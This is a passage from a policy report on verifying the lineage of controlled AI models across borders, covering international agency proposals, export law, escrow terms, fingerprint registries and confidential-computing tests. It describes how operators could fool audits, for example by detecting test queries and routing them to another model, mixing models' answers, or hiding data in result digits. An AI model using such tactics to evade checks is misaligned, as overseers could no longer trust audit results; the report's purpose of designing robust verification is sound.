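Most proposals for an international AI agency are about detecting large training runs. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggests an International AI Agency that would grow out of the network of national institutes. Its members would first run joint evaluations and agree on safeguards. Later the agency would monitor compliance and try out inspections of data centres. As an incentive, only countries that complied could import the most advanced chips.

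Under this plan, national regimes do most of the regulating, and the agency harmonises and monitors them. Belfield expects independent safety tests to require "structured access to the model, and perhaps the weights themselves", and names the national institutes as likely testers. A lineage system could divide the work the same way, with the institutes handling the weights and the agency checking how they do it. Access to chips could also give states a reason to have their developers file fingerprints.

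*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a stricter agreement led by the United States and China. It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24. An executive council, at first made up of the United States and China, would govern the agreement, and a technical body would coordinate the restrictions and their verification. Each country would also gather its own evidence, because neither would rely on the other or entirely on a shared body.

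Tracking chips and training runs would do little to catch the operator in B. It takes about two servers to run C's two-trillion-parameter model, far fewer than the thousands of chips needed to train one. Retraining needn't attract attention either. If the model uses all its parameters on every token, the operator could train it on

10^22 / (6 × 2 × 10^12) ≈ 8 × 10^8

or about 800 million tokens, before the extra training reached the lower threshold. That is ample for changing a model's manner and hiding its origin. If the agreement also counted the operations that went into the original model, the derivative would be far over the limit, but inspectors would first have to show what it derives from. In other words, they would need a lineage test.

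The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* likewise concentrates on computing power. In one scheme it describes, developers would notify their government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and the companies that supply the computers would check the notice before granting access. That notice would be a good point at which to open a registry entry, which C would complete with a fingerprint when training ends.

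The Board prefers techniques that let one side check a claim without seeing the other's secrets, and it doesn't propose that an international body keep weights. With confidential computing, a feature of recent chips, C would supply its model and the tester would supply its questions. Both would inspect the program beforehand, and each would learn only the final result. The Board warns that this may not withstand every attack by a state. It also mentions neutral data centres that the parties would build and guard together.

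### When depositing a copy is an export

An international body that wants a copy of C's model has to take it out of A, or at least give foreign staff access to it, and A's law may forbid both. Under the abandoned American rule of January 2025, whether the body could receive a copy would have depended on the city where it kept it. A vault in The Hague might have qualified for the exception because the Netherlands, unlike Austria and Switzerland, was on the list of exempt countries.

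Under China's draft catalogue, a Chinese developer would need permission to deposit a restricted model in any of these countries, but the body could collect the model's answers through a programming interface without a licence.

Even with the vault inside A, the body's foreign staff would need permission if A's rule also applies to people, as the American letter of June 2026 did. Staffing the vault only with A's citizens would avoid this, but then B would see little difference between the body and A's national institute.

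The nearest thing to a precedent for an exemption is in the Chemical Weapons Convention. It makes the samples that inspectors carry inviolable and exempts them from customs duties, although hazardous samples must still be transported under the relevant regulations. Neither provision replaces an export licence. For models, the states would have to specify in their agreement that a deposit with the body is a permitted transfer, then change their export laws to match.

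Without such an agreement, A could grant the body a licence for each model. But licences expire, and A could revoke one just before a test that might embarrass C. The licence would also have to cover onward transfers. If the body sent copies to two accredited laboratories in other countries, each shipment could be another export, and each laboratory would be another place to steal the model from. Sending fingerprints instead avoids most of these problems, but A should state in its law that fingerprints are not controlled. Otherwise a cautious lawyer at C could argue that a record computed from the weights discloses restricted technology.

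### The host, the staff and their immunity

The country that hosts the body will have opportunities to spy on it that other members lack, because local companies will supply its power and network connections and local police will guard the street. A large state with a strong AI industry could protect the vault but would also have reason to spy on it. A small state without such an industry would have less reason, but it may not be able to keep out the intelligence services of A and B. This is a serious objection to storing reference copies in a vault. It is less serious for a fingerprint registry, because the body could store several encrypted backups in different countries.

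Members would want to keep the host's officials out. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, an inspection team's offices and papers have the same protection as those of diplomats, and the inspectors are immune from prosecution. A headquarters agreement could give a vault similar protection, but it would also limit what the victims of a theft could do. If A believed that an employee had copied C's weights, A's police couldn't search the office or arrest the suspect.

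The Convention lets the Director-General waive a person's immunity when that immunity would impede justice. A body that holds weights should promise in advance to waive it in cases of theft. Even then, prosecution might deter later thefts but wouldn't recover the stolen weights.

States also care who does the testing. The Convention gives each member thirty days to refuse a proposed inspector and lets it withdraw its acceptance later. But once the OPCW has notified a state of an inspection, that state can't remove anyone from the team. The same rule would suit lineage tests because it would prevent B from rejecting a statistician after learning that the case concerns its own company.

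Finding enough acceptable testers could be difficult. Few specialists can both run a leading model and judge the statistics, and many of those have worked for C or one of its rivals. If A rejects everyone with ties to B, and B rejects everyone with ties to C's industry, hardly anyone may be left. Under the Convention, the Director-General takes such a shortage to the Executive Council. An AI body could ease the shortage by having C's engineers run the model at C's site while the body's testers choose the questions and check the equipment. OPCW inspectors work in a similar way, since they may not operate a facility themselves and have to ask its personnel to carry out an operation.

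### Paying for it

International organisations are short of money. WHO cut almost 3,000 positions, or 22% of its staff, in the first half of 2025, according to KFF's *The U.S. Government and the World Health Organization*. The UN Secretariat planned 21% fewer posts for 2026, as IISD's *Status Quo Untenable* reports. IAEA's *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* allows for no growth despite rising demand and leaves some activities without regular funding. The agency is also seeking extra resources for its laboratory work, including quality checks, reference materials and more capacity for environmental samples, according to its *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification*.

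A laboratory network can get through a year of reduced funding by testing fewer samples, but a vault can't safely dismiss a fifth of its guards, because a thief needs only one opportunity. By the rough estimate given earlier, a full SL4 security team would cost $20 million a year, so the members would have to set aside $200 million to fund it for ten years. If they pay year by year, A or B could weaken the vault by withholding its contribution, perhaps during a dispute.

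A fingerprint registry would need a few specialists, ordinary servers and a budget for witnesses' travel. If the money ran out, another organisation could take over the files. Developers could pay a filing fee, provided it didn't depend on test results.

### Three possible forms

The body could hold copies, hold only fingerprints, or hold neither and accredit the laboratories that do the testing. The UN has a light version of accreditation, in which member states propose laboratories that could analyse samples. They describe each laboratory's expertise, staff, equipment and safety level on a form from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), *Information to be provided by Member States*. Such a list records what governments believe their laboratories can do, which is weaker evidence than the OPCW's tests because laboratories can fail those tests.

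The Budapest Treaty, which covers deposits of microorganisms for patents, also relies on governments' word. A depositary gains international status when a member state assures the World Intellectual Property Organization that the depositary meets the treaty's requirements.

| | Holds copies | Holds only fingerprints | Only accredits laboratories |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it keeps | Runnable copies of controlled models | Fingerprints, secret questions, hashes | Practice models and laboratories' grades |
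| Closest precedent | None of the three bodies | The OPCW's database | The OPCW's proficiency tests |
| Who runs the lineage test | Its own staff | Accredited laboratories or its own staff | Accredited laboratories |
| Export licence | Needed for the deposit, and possibly for foreign staff | Probably not, if the law exempts fingerprints | Not for accreditation itself |
| Worst result of a theft | The controlled models spread | Operators learn how to disguise derivatives | Laboratories learn the answers to future proficiency tests |
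| Main weakness | Cost and danger | Depends on C for new fingerprints and fresh questions | Can't ensure that a sound reference exists |

If C and A both refuse to help, only a body with its own copies could run a new kind of test. This would matter most to B if the roles were reversed and B suspected a company in A of using a controlled Chinese model. B's government would let an international body hold that model only if it believed that A's intelligence services couldn't get into the vault. A would have the same worry about C's model, so the two states most likely to need such a vault are also the least likely to put models in it.

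A body that only accredits laboratories would be the easiest to agree on, but it wouldn't answer B's original objection. Even an excellent laboratory could receive a fingerprint that C made from the suspect model after the dispute began. To rule that out, somebody outside A has to receive the fingerprint and record the date before any dispute begins.

The best arrangement for most controlled models is a body that keeps fingerprints and accredits laboratories. Full copies would stay with C or with A's institute, and the body's inspectors would visit them as WHO's experts visit the smallpox laboratories. A could still block a visit, or refuse to let C compute a new fingerprint. The body should publish every refusal, so that B and the other members can take it into account.

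The member states could start with accreditation, before any of them has a controlled model to deposit. The organisers would retrain, merge and compress a set of open models, keep each model's ancestry secret, and send coded copies to the competing institutes. Every model would descend from published weights, so the institutes in A and B could probably both take part without an export licence.

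## Writing the escrow agreement: deposit, checking, release and return

Company C will want written terms before it hands over the reference to its model, no matter who keeps the reference. The usual arrangement is escrow, in which a third party holds an item and may use or release it only on conditions agreed beforehand. Software companies have long deposited source code this way, and inventors deposit microorganisms to support their patents. Neither system was designed for an item that must never leave the building, but their contracts and rules already deal with many of the same problems.

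### How software escrow works

A business that buys a program usually receives it in a form that computers can run but people can't easily change. If the supplier goes bankrupt, the business needs the source code to keep the program working. The supplier therefore deposits the code with an escrow agent, who hands it to the business if an agreed "release event" occurs. Escode's *Negotiating a Software Escrow Agreement* lists bankruptcy, administration (a form of insolvency) and failure to maintain the software among the release events in the standard agreement of NCC Group, a British security company. The parties also agree how long the supplier has to fix the problem.

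The supplier may deny that a release event has happened. Under a clause used by the storage company Iron Mountain and reproduced by Law Insider, the agent then keeps the material until both sides accept the release, the agreed procedure settles the dispute, or a court orders the release.

A deposit can be incomplete, or useless without know-how the supplier never wrote down, so escrow agents sell several levels of checking. The table lists four levels from Escode's *Software Escrow Testing & Verification* and adds what a custodian could do with C's model.

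| Level | What it confirms for software | Equivalent for C's model | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry level | The files are present | The weight file opens and matches its hash | A model that doesn't run |
| Independent build | The supplier can rebuild the program from the deposit | C can load the deposit on a clean machine and get answers | Know-how that only C's engineers have |
| User assured | The customer's own team can rebuild it | The custodian's staff can run the model without C's help | A working copy of the wrong model |
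| Replication | The whole cloud environment works elsewhere | The model gives the same answers as the live service | A service that shows the custodian a different model from the one customers use |

Escrow agents promise little about a deposit, even after testing it. For example, NCC Group's *Terms and Conditions for Escrow Services* (2018) state that a test report does not guarantee that anyone can build a working program from the deposit.

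### How the Budapest Treaty works

A patent has to describe an invention well enough for others to reproduce it, which is hard to do in words for a new bacterium, so many patent offices accept or require a deposited sample. The Budapest Treaty of 1977, administered by the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), lets an inventor make one deposit instead of one in every country, according to WIPO's summary. Under the treaty text published by WIPO, a member state that allows or requires deposits must accept one made with any recognised depositary, along with the date the depositary gives for it. No such rule would require B to accept the date of C's fingerprint.

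WIPO's *Regulations Under the Budapest Treaty* (2023) allow a government agency or a private body to be a depositary. The depositary issues a signed receipt with the date and a number, tests whether the organism is alive, and stores it for at least 30 years and for at least five years after the latest request for a sample. It may charge a single storage fee for the whole period, and the fee can't vary with the depositor's nationality. The depositor promises not to withdraw the organism. According to WIPO's *General Requirements for Deposit and Furnishing of Samples*, that promise holds even if the inventor abandons the patent application.

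Payment in advance would suit a model custodian that depends on rival states for its money. Thirty years is a sensible period for storing fingerprints but not full copies, because at the invented theft risk of 2% a year used earlier, a copy would have about a 45% chance of being stolen in that time.

Depositaries send samples to patent offices, to anyone the depositor authorises, and to anyone a patent office certifies as legally entitled. In both systems the recipient gets the item itself, and handing over a controlled model could be the transfer the law forbids. In a model escrow, "release" therefore has to mean permission to run one specified test on the copy, with only the scores leaving the room.

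### Who may ask for a test, and who may refuse

A depositor can't stop a patent office from getting a sample. Under the regulations published by WIPO, the office must declare that it has a relevant application or patent and will use the sample and any resulting information only in that patent procedure. The depositary must promptly tell the depositor that it has sent the sample and enclose a copy of the request.

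A model escrow could use much the same wording. An authority listed in the agreement, such as A's export office, would make the request and name the suspect model, the suspected parent and the test. It would promise to use the scores and logs only for that case. If the custodian holds everything needed for the test, C would hear about it afterwards and couldn't prepare for it.

The company in B should also be able to ask for a test, because it can lose customers over a public accusation long before a court hears the case. The international body could certify its request, as a patent office does for a competitor who wants a sample. But an operator with unlimited tests could retrain its model slightly, test it, and repeat until the score fell below the threshold. The agreement should therefore allow one test for each version the operator has already released to customers. The custodian should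 report the result only after the operator has handed over a saved copy or a fixed set of answers.

C will want a veto over requests from anyone but its own government. The Iron Mountain clause would nearly give it one, because C could dispute every request and wait for a court order. Meanwhile, the operator in B could alter or withdraw the suspect model. A fairer clause would give C ten days to object on listed grounds, such as that the request names the wrong model. The custodian would save the suspect model's answers on the first day, and the test would go ahead unless a judge stopped it.

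The Budapest depositaries may not even tell outsiders whether a particular deposit exists. C wants the same secrecy for an unreleased model, but B needs to check the date. The custodian can satisfy both by publishing each hash with its date and a code number, but not the model's name.

### Which versions C deposits, and when

Escrow London's *Single Beneficiary SaaS Escrow Agreement Template* gives the supplier twenty business days to make the first deposit and requires another after each new release. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, describes a 30-day limit under NCC's agreements. These deadlines are soon enough to protect a customer if the supplier goes bankrupt, but too late to protect a model against theft, which can happen before release. C should send a hash on the day each stage of training ends, and the fingerprints before anyone outside the training team gets access to the model. If the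 agreement requires a full copy, C can wait to send it until it has inspected the vault.

A new version should never replace an old one in the registry, because a stolen model descends from whichever version the thief took. If C updates its model every week, a year of full copies would take up 208 terabytes and put 52 models at risk of theft. C could instead deposit hashes and fingerprints for every version. If the agreement also calls for full copies, C could deposit them only for versions that come from a new training run.

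Software escrow agents typically test a deposit at the start and again after significant changes or once a year, according to Al Tamimi's *Software escrow*. The custodian of a weight file can check that the encrypted file is unchanged without opening it, but the software and hardware that run the model will age. The custodian should store C's serving software with the weights and run the model again only when it replaces its machines, since every session exposes the weights.

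### Checking that the deposit is the controlled model

Patent depositaries check much more carefully that an organism is alive than that it is the right one. BELSPO's *The Budapest Treaty*, a 1998 code of practice for depositaries, notes that they don't check an organism's identity extensively. If a depositary purifies a contaminated culture, it sends the depositor a sample to verify, and may take the lack of a reply within a set period, such as three months, as confirmation. The American rule, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Viability of deposit*, requires a test to show only that the organism can reproduce, not that it does what the patent describes.

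Patent offices can accept this because a wrong deposit mostly harms the depositor. Competitors may eventually get samples, and an organism that doesn't match the patent puts the patent at risk. C has no such reason to be careful, because nobody else will receive its model. If C fears that a test will reveal a leak, a wrong deposit even protects C. C could deposit an old checkpoint, a weaker version, or the right model with its weights disguised.

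A cryptographic hash doesn't prevent any of this, because C can hash any file. The custodian has to link the file to the model C's customers use and to the training run that produced that model.

#### Comparing the deposit with the live service

The custodian can run the deposited model with the live service's chat format, temperature and hidden instructions, then send the same prompts to both. The live service won't always give the same answer to the same prompt, so the custodian should send it each prompt twice and use the rate at which its answers match as the baseline.

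Suppose that on 1,000 prompts the two rounds of live answers start with the same token 91% of the time, and the deposit agrees with the live service 90% of the time. The *z* formula from the agreement test gives about 0.8, which chance easily explains. If C had deposited last year's version and it agreed with the live service 78% of the time, *z* would be about 8.

In a lineage test the tester looks for unusual similarity, but here the custodian hopes to find no difference, and a small enough test will never find one. To reliably notice a drop from 91% to 89%, the custodian needs about 7,200 prompts, which puts the gap at four times its standard error:

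0.02 / √(2 × 0.9 × 0.1 / 7,200) = 4

C could also recognise the custodian's account and serve it the deposited model while giving everyone else a better one. The custodian should therefore ask its questions over several weeks through ordinary customer accounts, including some with resellers. It also has to know whether C sends easy questions to a cheaper model, because the service as a whole would then match no single file.

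Even a perfect match in answers doesn't prove that the weights are the same. C could rewrite the matrices with the disguise a dishonest operator would use, and deposit the result. The model would answer as before, but some comparisons with stolen weights would fail. To rule this out, a witness can visit C's data centre, choose serving machines at random and hash the weights on them. If a share *q* of the machines runs something other than the deposited model, the chance that *n* random checks all miss it is

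(1 − *q*)^*n*

With *q* at 20% and 20 checks, that is about 1.2%. Serving machines often store weights in a different format from the original file, so the witness would also have to convert the deposit with C's software and check that the hashes match.

#### Tying the deposit to training records

If C has not released a model, the custodian cannot compare it with a public service and has to rely more on training records. As training proceeds, C can send the custodian hashes of its checkpoints, its logs and the order of its training examples, which would make it hard for C to invent a different history later.

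The custodian can use the training-order test described earlier to check the deposit against these records. Because it has the weights, it can read the exact probabilities instead of estimating them. A retrained or disguised version would also pass this test, so the custodian still needs the comparison with the machines in service.

A witness can also choose a short stretch between two checkpoints at random and have C repeat it. Repeating 0.01% of a run of 10^26 operations takes 10^22 operations, which a thousand processors, each performing 10^15 operations a second, can finish in less than three hours. The result won't match the later checkpoint bit for bit, because parallel processors add numbers in varying orders. Somebody has to decide beforehand how large a difference is acceptable, and no public experiment on a model of this size has produced a figure.

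### Claiming somebody else's model

A dishonest depositor can also use a registry to attack a competitor. C could deposit answers from the service in B as a fingerprint of its own model. If C had stolen B's weights, it could deposit a complete working copy.

*RAI2* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes a registration scheme designed with this danger in mind. The owner of a model or dataset sends a trusted third party a cryptographic commitment, a string computed from the item and some random data. The string reveals nothing about the item, but the owner can't later pass off a different item as the one registered. The random data matters most for short records, because without it an outsider could hash every plausible guess and see which one matches the string.

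When two parties claim the same model, the one that registered it first wins. The third party queries the suspect model directly, because a suspect who has to upload a model could send an unrelated one. In experiments on image classifiers and small text classifiers, Dong and colleagues identified fine-tuned copies with 99.75% accuracy. This is weak evidence of how accurate the method would be on large chat models.

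Giving priority to the earlier registration fails if a thief takes an unfinished model and registers it before the owner does. C can reduce that risk by sending commitments throughout the training run. The rule also fails if the true owner never registers. The company in B may not deal with A's registry, so C could fingerprint B's model the day it launches and hold the only registration.

The custodian should therefore give no weight to a fingerprint dated after the suspect model first became available, unless it has checked the deposit against C's own service and training records. B should be allowed to respond with its own dated checkpoints and training logs, wherever it keeps them. A thief who took only the finished weights won't have a matching training history.

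#### What Chain & Hash adds

Russinovich and colleagues list unforgeability among the properties a fingerprint needs, so Chain & Hash uses a hash function to select the planted answers.

C could, however, keep changing the questions until the hash happens to pick replies that B's model already gives. Suppose C knows B's ordinary reply to each of ten questions and puts those replies on its list of 256 possible answers. Each reply then has a 1 in 256 chance of selection, and the chance that at least two of the ten match is

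1 − (255/256)¹⁰ − 10 × (1/256) × (255/256)⁹ ≈ 0.00067

C would need about 1,500 attempts on average, which a laptop can make in moments. Requiring ten matches out of ten would make the search hopeless, but would also miss real derivatives that have lost some planted answers. A dated deposit solves the problem without that drawback. If C deposited its questions and list before anyone outside B could query B's model, it had no replies to fit them to.

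C might still deposit a very large number of question sets and later open only one that matches by chance. At the false-match rate given earlier, 0.000045, about one set in 22,000 would match an unrelated model. The custodian should number each depositor's sets and state the total whenever it opens one.

### Liability for a leak, and export licences

Kilpatrick Townsend's *Software Source Code Escrow Agreements* notes that software escrow agents typically resist liability for releasing source code. NCC Group limits its total liability to £2.5 million in most cases and excludes lost profits. That cap is a few per cent of the reported cost of training GPT-4, even before counting the harm other people could do with a stolen model.

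That limit is reasonable for most fingerprints. For a full copy, C would want a much higher limit, and few custodians could pay it. If a leak would cost $1 billion and had a 2% chance of happening each year, an insurer would need $20 million a year just to cover the expected loss. Only a government could realistically guarantee $1 billion, and compensation wouldn't get the weights back. The agreement should therefore concentrate on prevention. It should specify a security level, allow C to carry out inspections, and require the custodian to report any suspected breach within hours.

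After a leak, C and the custodian would each blame the other, because both hold the same model. Nasery and colleagues suggest that developers who license a model to several hosts plant different secret keys in each copy. C could likewise mark the custodian's copy with *M* questions, choosing each planted answer at random from *k* plausible ones. A model that never saw those choices gives each planted answer with a probability of at most 1/*k*, so the chance that it gives more than *m* of them is at most

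exp(−(2/*M*) × (*m* − *M*/*k*)²)

With 100 questions, three possible answers to each and a threshold of 60, this is about seven in ten million. The limit also applies to C's own copy, which never learned the custodian's answers. If a leaked model gives more than 60 of them, it almost certainly came from the custodian's copy. (C must not keep a copy of the marked version, or it could leak that one and blame the custodian.)

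Marking the copy changes its weights, so its hash no longer matches the original's. A witness would have to check the original first, watch C make the marked copy from it, and record both hashes.

A standard software contract would also fail because of export controls. Under NCC Group's verification terms, the owner and the client guarantee that no export controls apply to the material. C couldn't truthfully guarantee that for a controlled model. NCC may also refuse to do anything that might breach such controls, and it doesn't have to apply for a licence. A model escrow agreement therefore has to specify who applies for each licence, including those for foreign staff, and what happens if A refuses one.

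The Budapest Treaty does not override A's law either. Its members agree only that it is "highly desirable" to limit restrictions on deposits to those needed for national security, health or the environment, and A would surely cite national security.

### When the control ends or somebody fails

A control can end suddenly, as the American one on Anthropic's models did after eighteen days, and can return just as fast. The custodian shouldn't destroy its copy on the day the control ends, because a case about an earlier theft may still be open. The agreement could set the destruction date six months later, provided no case is pending and C still keeps the model. The custodian can keep the hashes and fingerprints for the full 30 years.

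If C goes bankrupt, the usual software clause would give its customers the deposit, which is wrong for controlled weights. Bankruptcy should instead trigger a freeze, so that nobody may sell or delete the weights until a successor accepts C's duties. Al Tamimi lists the transfer of rights to a new owner without continued escrow protection as a typical release event. For a model, the agreement should forbid such a transfer, and a foreign buyer would also need an export licence. If no successor comes forward, C's bankruptcy is one of the better reasons to move a full copy to the custodian, because the last other copy may disappear.

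The custodian can also fail. When a Budapest depositary stops work, the state that vouched for it must do all it can to have the samples and files moved to another depositary. If the organism has died, the depositor can make a new deposit and keep the original date, provided earlier tests found the organism alive and the new sample arrives within three months of the notice. The depositor also signs a statement that the new sample is the same organism as the original. If someone disputes this, who has to prove it depends on national law.

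Models are easier to replace because a hash shows whether a new file is identical to the old one, so nobody has to trust C's signature. If a custodian is failing, it can destroy its copy and C can deliver another to the new custodian, which avoids shipping weights between vaults.

The treaty takes too long to remove a bad depositary. Before another member can ask the Assembly to withdraw the depositary's status, the state that vouched for it gets six months to fix the problem. An insecure model vault should have to stop all tests and lock up its copies immediately, while the members decide whether to remove it.

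### Proving that the copy is gone

These agreements often provide for "return", but returning a digital file achieves little because the sender can keep a copy. C should ask for destruction instead, although nobody can fully prove that every copy has been destroyed.

C's representative can witness some steps, such as comparing the disks' serial numbers with the custodian's records and watching a machine shred the disks. If the custodian divided the encryption key among several holders, they can also destroy their shares, which makes any forgotten encrypted backup unreadable. But a holder might have written down a share, and someone might have copied the weights while the model was running.

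The custodian's logs provide evidence about that second danger. If a separate machine recorded every session, and only a few megabytes ever left the room, nobody took 4 terabytes through the monitored connection. Someone could still have used a hidden disk or an unrecorded connection. The secret keys planted in the copy would identify it if it surfaced years later, so the custodian's liability should continue after the destruction for as long as a leaked copy could do harm.

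### Dividing custody

C, A's institute and an international body can divide the material among themselves instead of choosing a single custodian, so that none of them has everything it would need to cheat.

#### A sealed copy with the developer and its hash with the institute

C keeps an encrypted copy on offline disks, and A's institute keeps the hash and one share of the key. This arrangement keeps the institute from using the model for its government's purposes, gives thieves no new site to attack, and stops C from substituting another model later.

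C can still lose the disks or refuse to produce them. If it can't supply a file that matches the hash, any accusation that depends on the file should fail. This rule doesn't punish a company that wants to hide a leak, so A also needs a fine larger than what C would save by hiding it. The institute could still help C conceal a leak that would embarrass A's government.

#### Fingerprints with an international body and copies at home

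C's fingerprints go to an international body on the day they are made, so B need not fear that the reference was invented after the dispute began. The body never has to guard a runnable model.

B still has to trust whoever checked that the fingerprints came from the right model. The original also stays in A, so C or A's institute could refuse to compute new fingerprints if it expected an unwelcome result.

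#### Keys shared by rival states

A and B could each hold one share of the key to an encrypted copy stored in A, with both shares needed to open it. A's defence ministry couldn't then use the copy secretly, because B's institute would have to help open it. B couldn't open it alone either, so A wouldn't have to trust B with the weights.

The drawback is that each state gets a veto. B's institute could withhold its share whenever a company in B was the suspect. An international body could hold a third share, with any two holders able to open the copy. This would break the deadlock, but it would also let A and the body act without B. As a compromise, the body could promise to use its share in B's place only after giving B thirty days to object before an arbitrator. The cryptography wouldn't enforce that promise, so B would still have to trust the body to keep it.

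A divided key protects the copy only while the copy is locked, so observers from both states would have to inspect the room before each test and stay until the staff had cleared the machines' memory. A's lawyers would also have to decide whether one share of the key, which reveals nothing by itself, counts as controlled technology when it crosses the border.

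## Running a disputed test when neither side will hand over its model

In the invented case, A's export office names the service in B as the suspect and Company C's model as the suspected parent. C won't release its reference copy, because a leak would spread the model that the law restricts. The operator in B won't release its weights either. It may have built a valuable model honestly, it has no reason to trust its accuser, and B's export law may forbid the transfer.

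Suppose both states accept an international body as coordinator, and the body appoints two accredited laboratories as testers. The coordinator deals with the companies, and the testers see only what the coordinator passes on.

### Fixing the plan before anyone has a score

The coordinator first uses ordinary customer accounts to save several thousand answers from the service in B, before the operator hears of the request. If the operator later changes the model, comparing new answers with the saved ones will show it.

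The coordinator then writes a plan and lodges a hash of it with both governments. As in a test at C's own site, the plan fixes the method, comparison models, threshold and number of runs. It also has to define a match. *Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification* (2026) offers a workable definition, in which the tester tries to show that the suspect behaves enough like the source model's family to reach a threshold chosen beforehand, rather than that two files are identical.

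The threshold has to allow for settings the testers can't see, such as the temperature or hidden instructions. *CertClaim* (2026), a method for checking which model a coding service runs, requires the chance of falsely accusing an honest provider to stay below a chosen limit in every authorised configuration, however many questions the auditor asks.

The coordinator can approach that standard by measuring the comparison models under many plausible settings and basing the threshold on the worst case. Suppose unrelated models agree with C's reference on at most 54% of prompts under standard settings, but on up to 58% when they run with long hidden instructions. The threshold must then be above 58%. Some real derivatives will score below it, so the plan needs a third verdict, "inconclusive", for scores that support neither side.

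### Questions through the ordinary interface

The public service can be queried without the operator's cooperation. This works for a model of any size and costs little. The operator sees the questions but reveals nothing that a customer couldn't get. C supplies only the answers from its reference copy.

The operator can evade the test because it chooses which model answers each question. Tian trained a simple text classifier that recognised 98% of common test questions, such as requests for a random number, and mistook 1% of real users' requests for tests. A dishonest reseller could use such a classifier to send test questions to the genuine model. The operator in B could instead send them to an unrelated open model.

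*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) points out that operators can also mix two models' answers at random. They don't need to recognise the test to do this. In the earlier example of the agreement test, the suspect agreed with C's reference on 62% of 1,000 prompts and the closest unrelated model agreed with it on 54%, so *z* was 3.6. If the operator diverts half the requests to a model that agrees 54% of the time, the suspect's rate falls to 58% and *z* to 1.8.

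The coordinator can scatter less obvious questions, such as factual fill-in-the-blank questions, among everyday requests. Tian's classifier detected none of the fill-in-the-blank questions until it had seen an example, and then it detected 40%. If the result is still disputed, the testers will need a copy of the suspect model that the operator can't swap between questions.

### Two rooms at a closed site

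Both companies can bring their encrypted models to a closed site, where each has its own room and servers. C's engineers load C's model in one room, and the operator's engineers load the suspect model in the other. The coordinator carries the same prompts into both rooms on disks and carries the answers out. Neither company enters the other's room, and the testers don't enter either room.

The companies can compare weights in much the same way. A fingerprinting program that both sides have read runs in both rooms, and only the fingerprints leave. Each company reveals a few thousand numbers and perhaps a hint of its model's design.

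This already works for the largest models, because the computers run ordinary software. With two servers per model at the assumed $500,000 each, the equipment would cost $2 million. Trusting the site is harder, since whoever controls the building could hide a camera or alter a server. C may also need an export licence to bring its model, and the operator may need one from B.

If no licence is available, each model can stay in its own country, with witnesses from the coordinator and the other side present at both sites. The witnesses would then have to detect tampering on servers that one of the parties owns.

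### Secure hardware that runs only approved code

Confidential computing runs a program inside an enclave, an area protected even from the machine's owner. The manufacturer builds a unique secret into each chip. The chip encrypts the program's memory and signs a hash of the software it has loaded. This signed statement, called an attestation, lets C and the operator check that the enclave contains the program they both approved. They send in their encrypted weights only after this check. The program then compares the models, releases a score and shuts down.

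In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) tried this with real secrets on both sides. Google supplied the weights of its Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite model, and AVERI, a research institute that works on AI evaluation, supplied unused safety-test prompts from the industry consortium MLCommons. Both were loaded into an enclave with one NVIDIA H100 processor. Trask and colleagues reported a slowdown of under 5% and found that legal agreements and code review were a bigger obstacle than computing.

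In this design, a company that wants to keep parts of its code secret can black them out if software confirms that they call only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out. But the team judged that rebuilding all of Google's proprietary code from open parts would take too much work, so nobody could check all of it this way, and AVERI accepted that. Google also owned the model, supplied the cloud machine and verified the attestation. The operator in B would probably not accept C in all those roles.

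Larger models needn't run much slower under confidential computing. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, tested models of up to 397 billion parameters on a well-configured server with eight B200 processors and measured losses of about 1 to 3% for answering questions. Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, found losses of 13 to 27% on the newer B300 before they adjusted the software. Both teams work for companies in that business, but even a 27% loss hardly matters for a test that takes minutes.

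Memory is a bigger constraint. Eight B200s have about 1.5 terabytes of usable memory in total, so C's 4-terabyte model would need three such servers. Neither study covers more than one server, and Trask and colleagues leave linked servers to future work. Even within one server, Yin and Wang found that a customer can't yet verify the software controlling the switches that join the processors.

Comparing weights avoids most of this, because the program can read the two files layer by layer. Yin and Wang measured about 11 gigabytes per second going into a single protected B300. At that rate, reading two 4-terabyte models would take about twelve minutes. With both full sets of weights, the program could also look for shuffled coordinates and undo the shuffling. Nobody appears to have published such a test, but it is the most promising use of secure hardware for a model of this size.

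The program should round its score to two decimal places. Harack, Trager and colleagues warn in *Verification for International AI Governance* that someone could smuggle data out in the last digits of a result, where it would look like noise.

The remaining doubt is whether the chips can withstand an attack by a government. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) says existing chips may not be secure enough against a well-resourced state. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) suggests repeating a test on different manufacturers' hardware, so that each party can rely on the attestation it trusts. This makes the result harder to fake but the models easier to steal, because a thief needs to break only one of the systems.

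### A jointly verified data centre

Harack and colleagues describe how a neutral data centre, like the one the UN's scientific advisers mention, could work. The parties would inspect it together, and the operator would let inspectors check the hardware in its own data centre. While serving customers, that hardware would issue cryptographic commitments to the model and its records. The operator would later submit the model and records to a protected program at the neutral site. The program would check them against the commitments, run the agreed test and publish only the result. The site would then delete the data.

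This ties the test to the model that actually answered customers, which a copy delivered for the test can't do by itself. Harack and colleagues know of no existing system that fully achieves this ideal, though they think states could approximate it within a few years with a serious effort. Nobody has built such a site, so there are no measured costs. One obstacle is that inspectors can't examine the whole structure of an advanced chip without destroying it.

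They also suggest several neutral sites in different jurisdictions, so that a state could have a contested result checked elsewhere. Since a lineage test needs only a few servers, A and B could begin with one jointly guarded room. Moving C's weights out of A would still require permission.

### Cryptographic comparison without disclosure

Cryptography can in principle replace trust in the building and the chips. In one family of methods, a model runs on encrypted data, or on data divided among several parties so that none of them can read it. Das, Azad and Saxena (2026) reviewed 62 such systems in *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference*. The largest model run with full conventional protection has stayed at 13 billion parameters since 2024.

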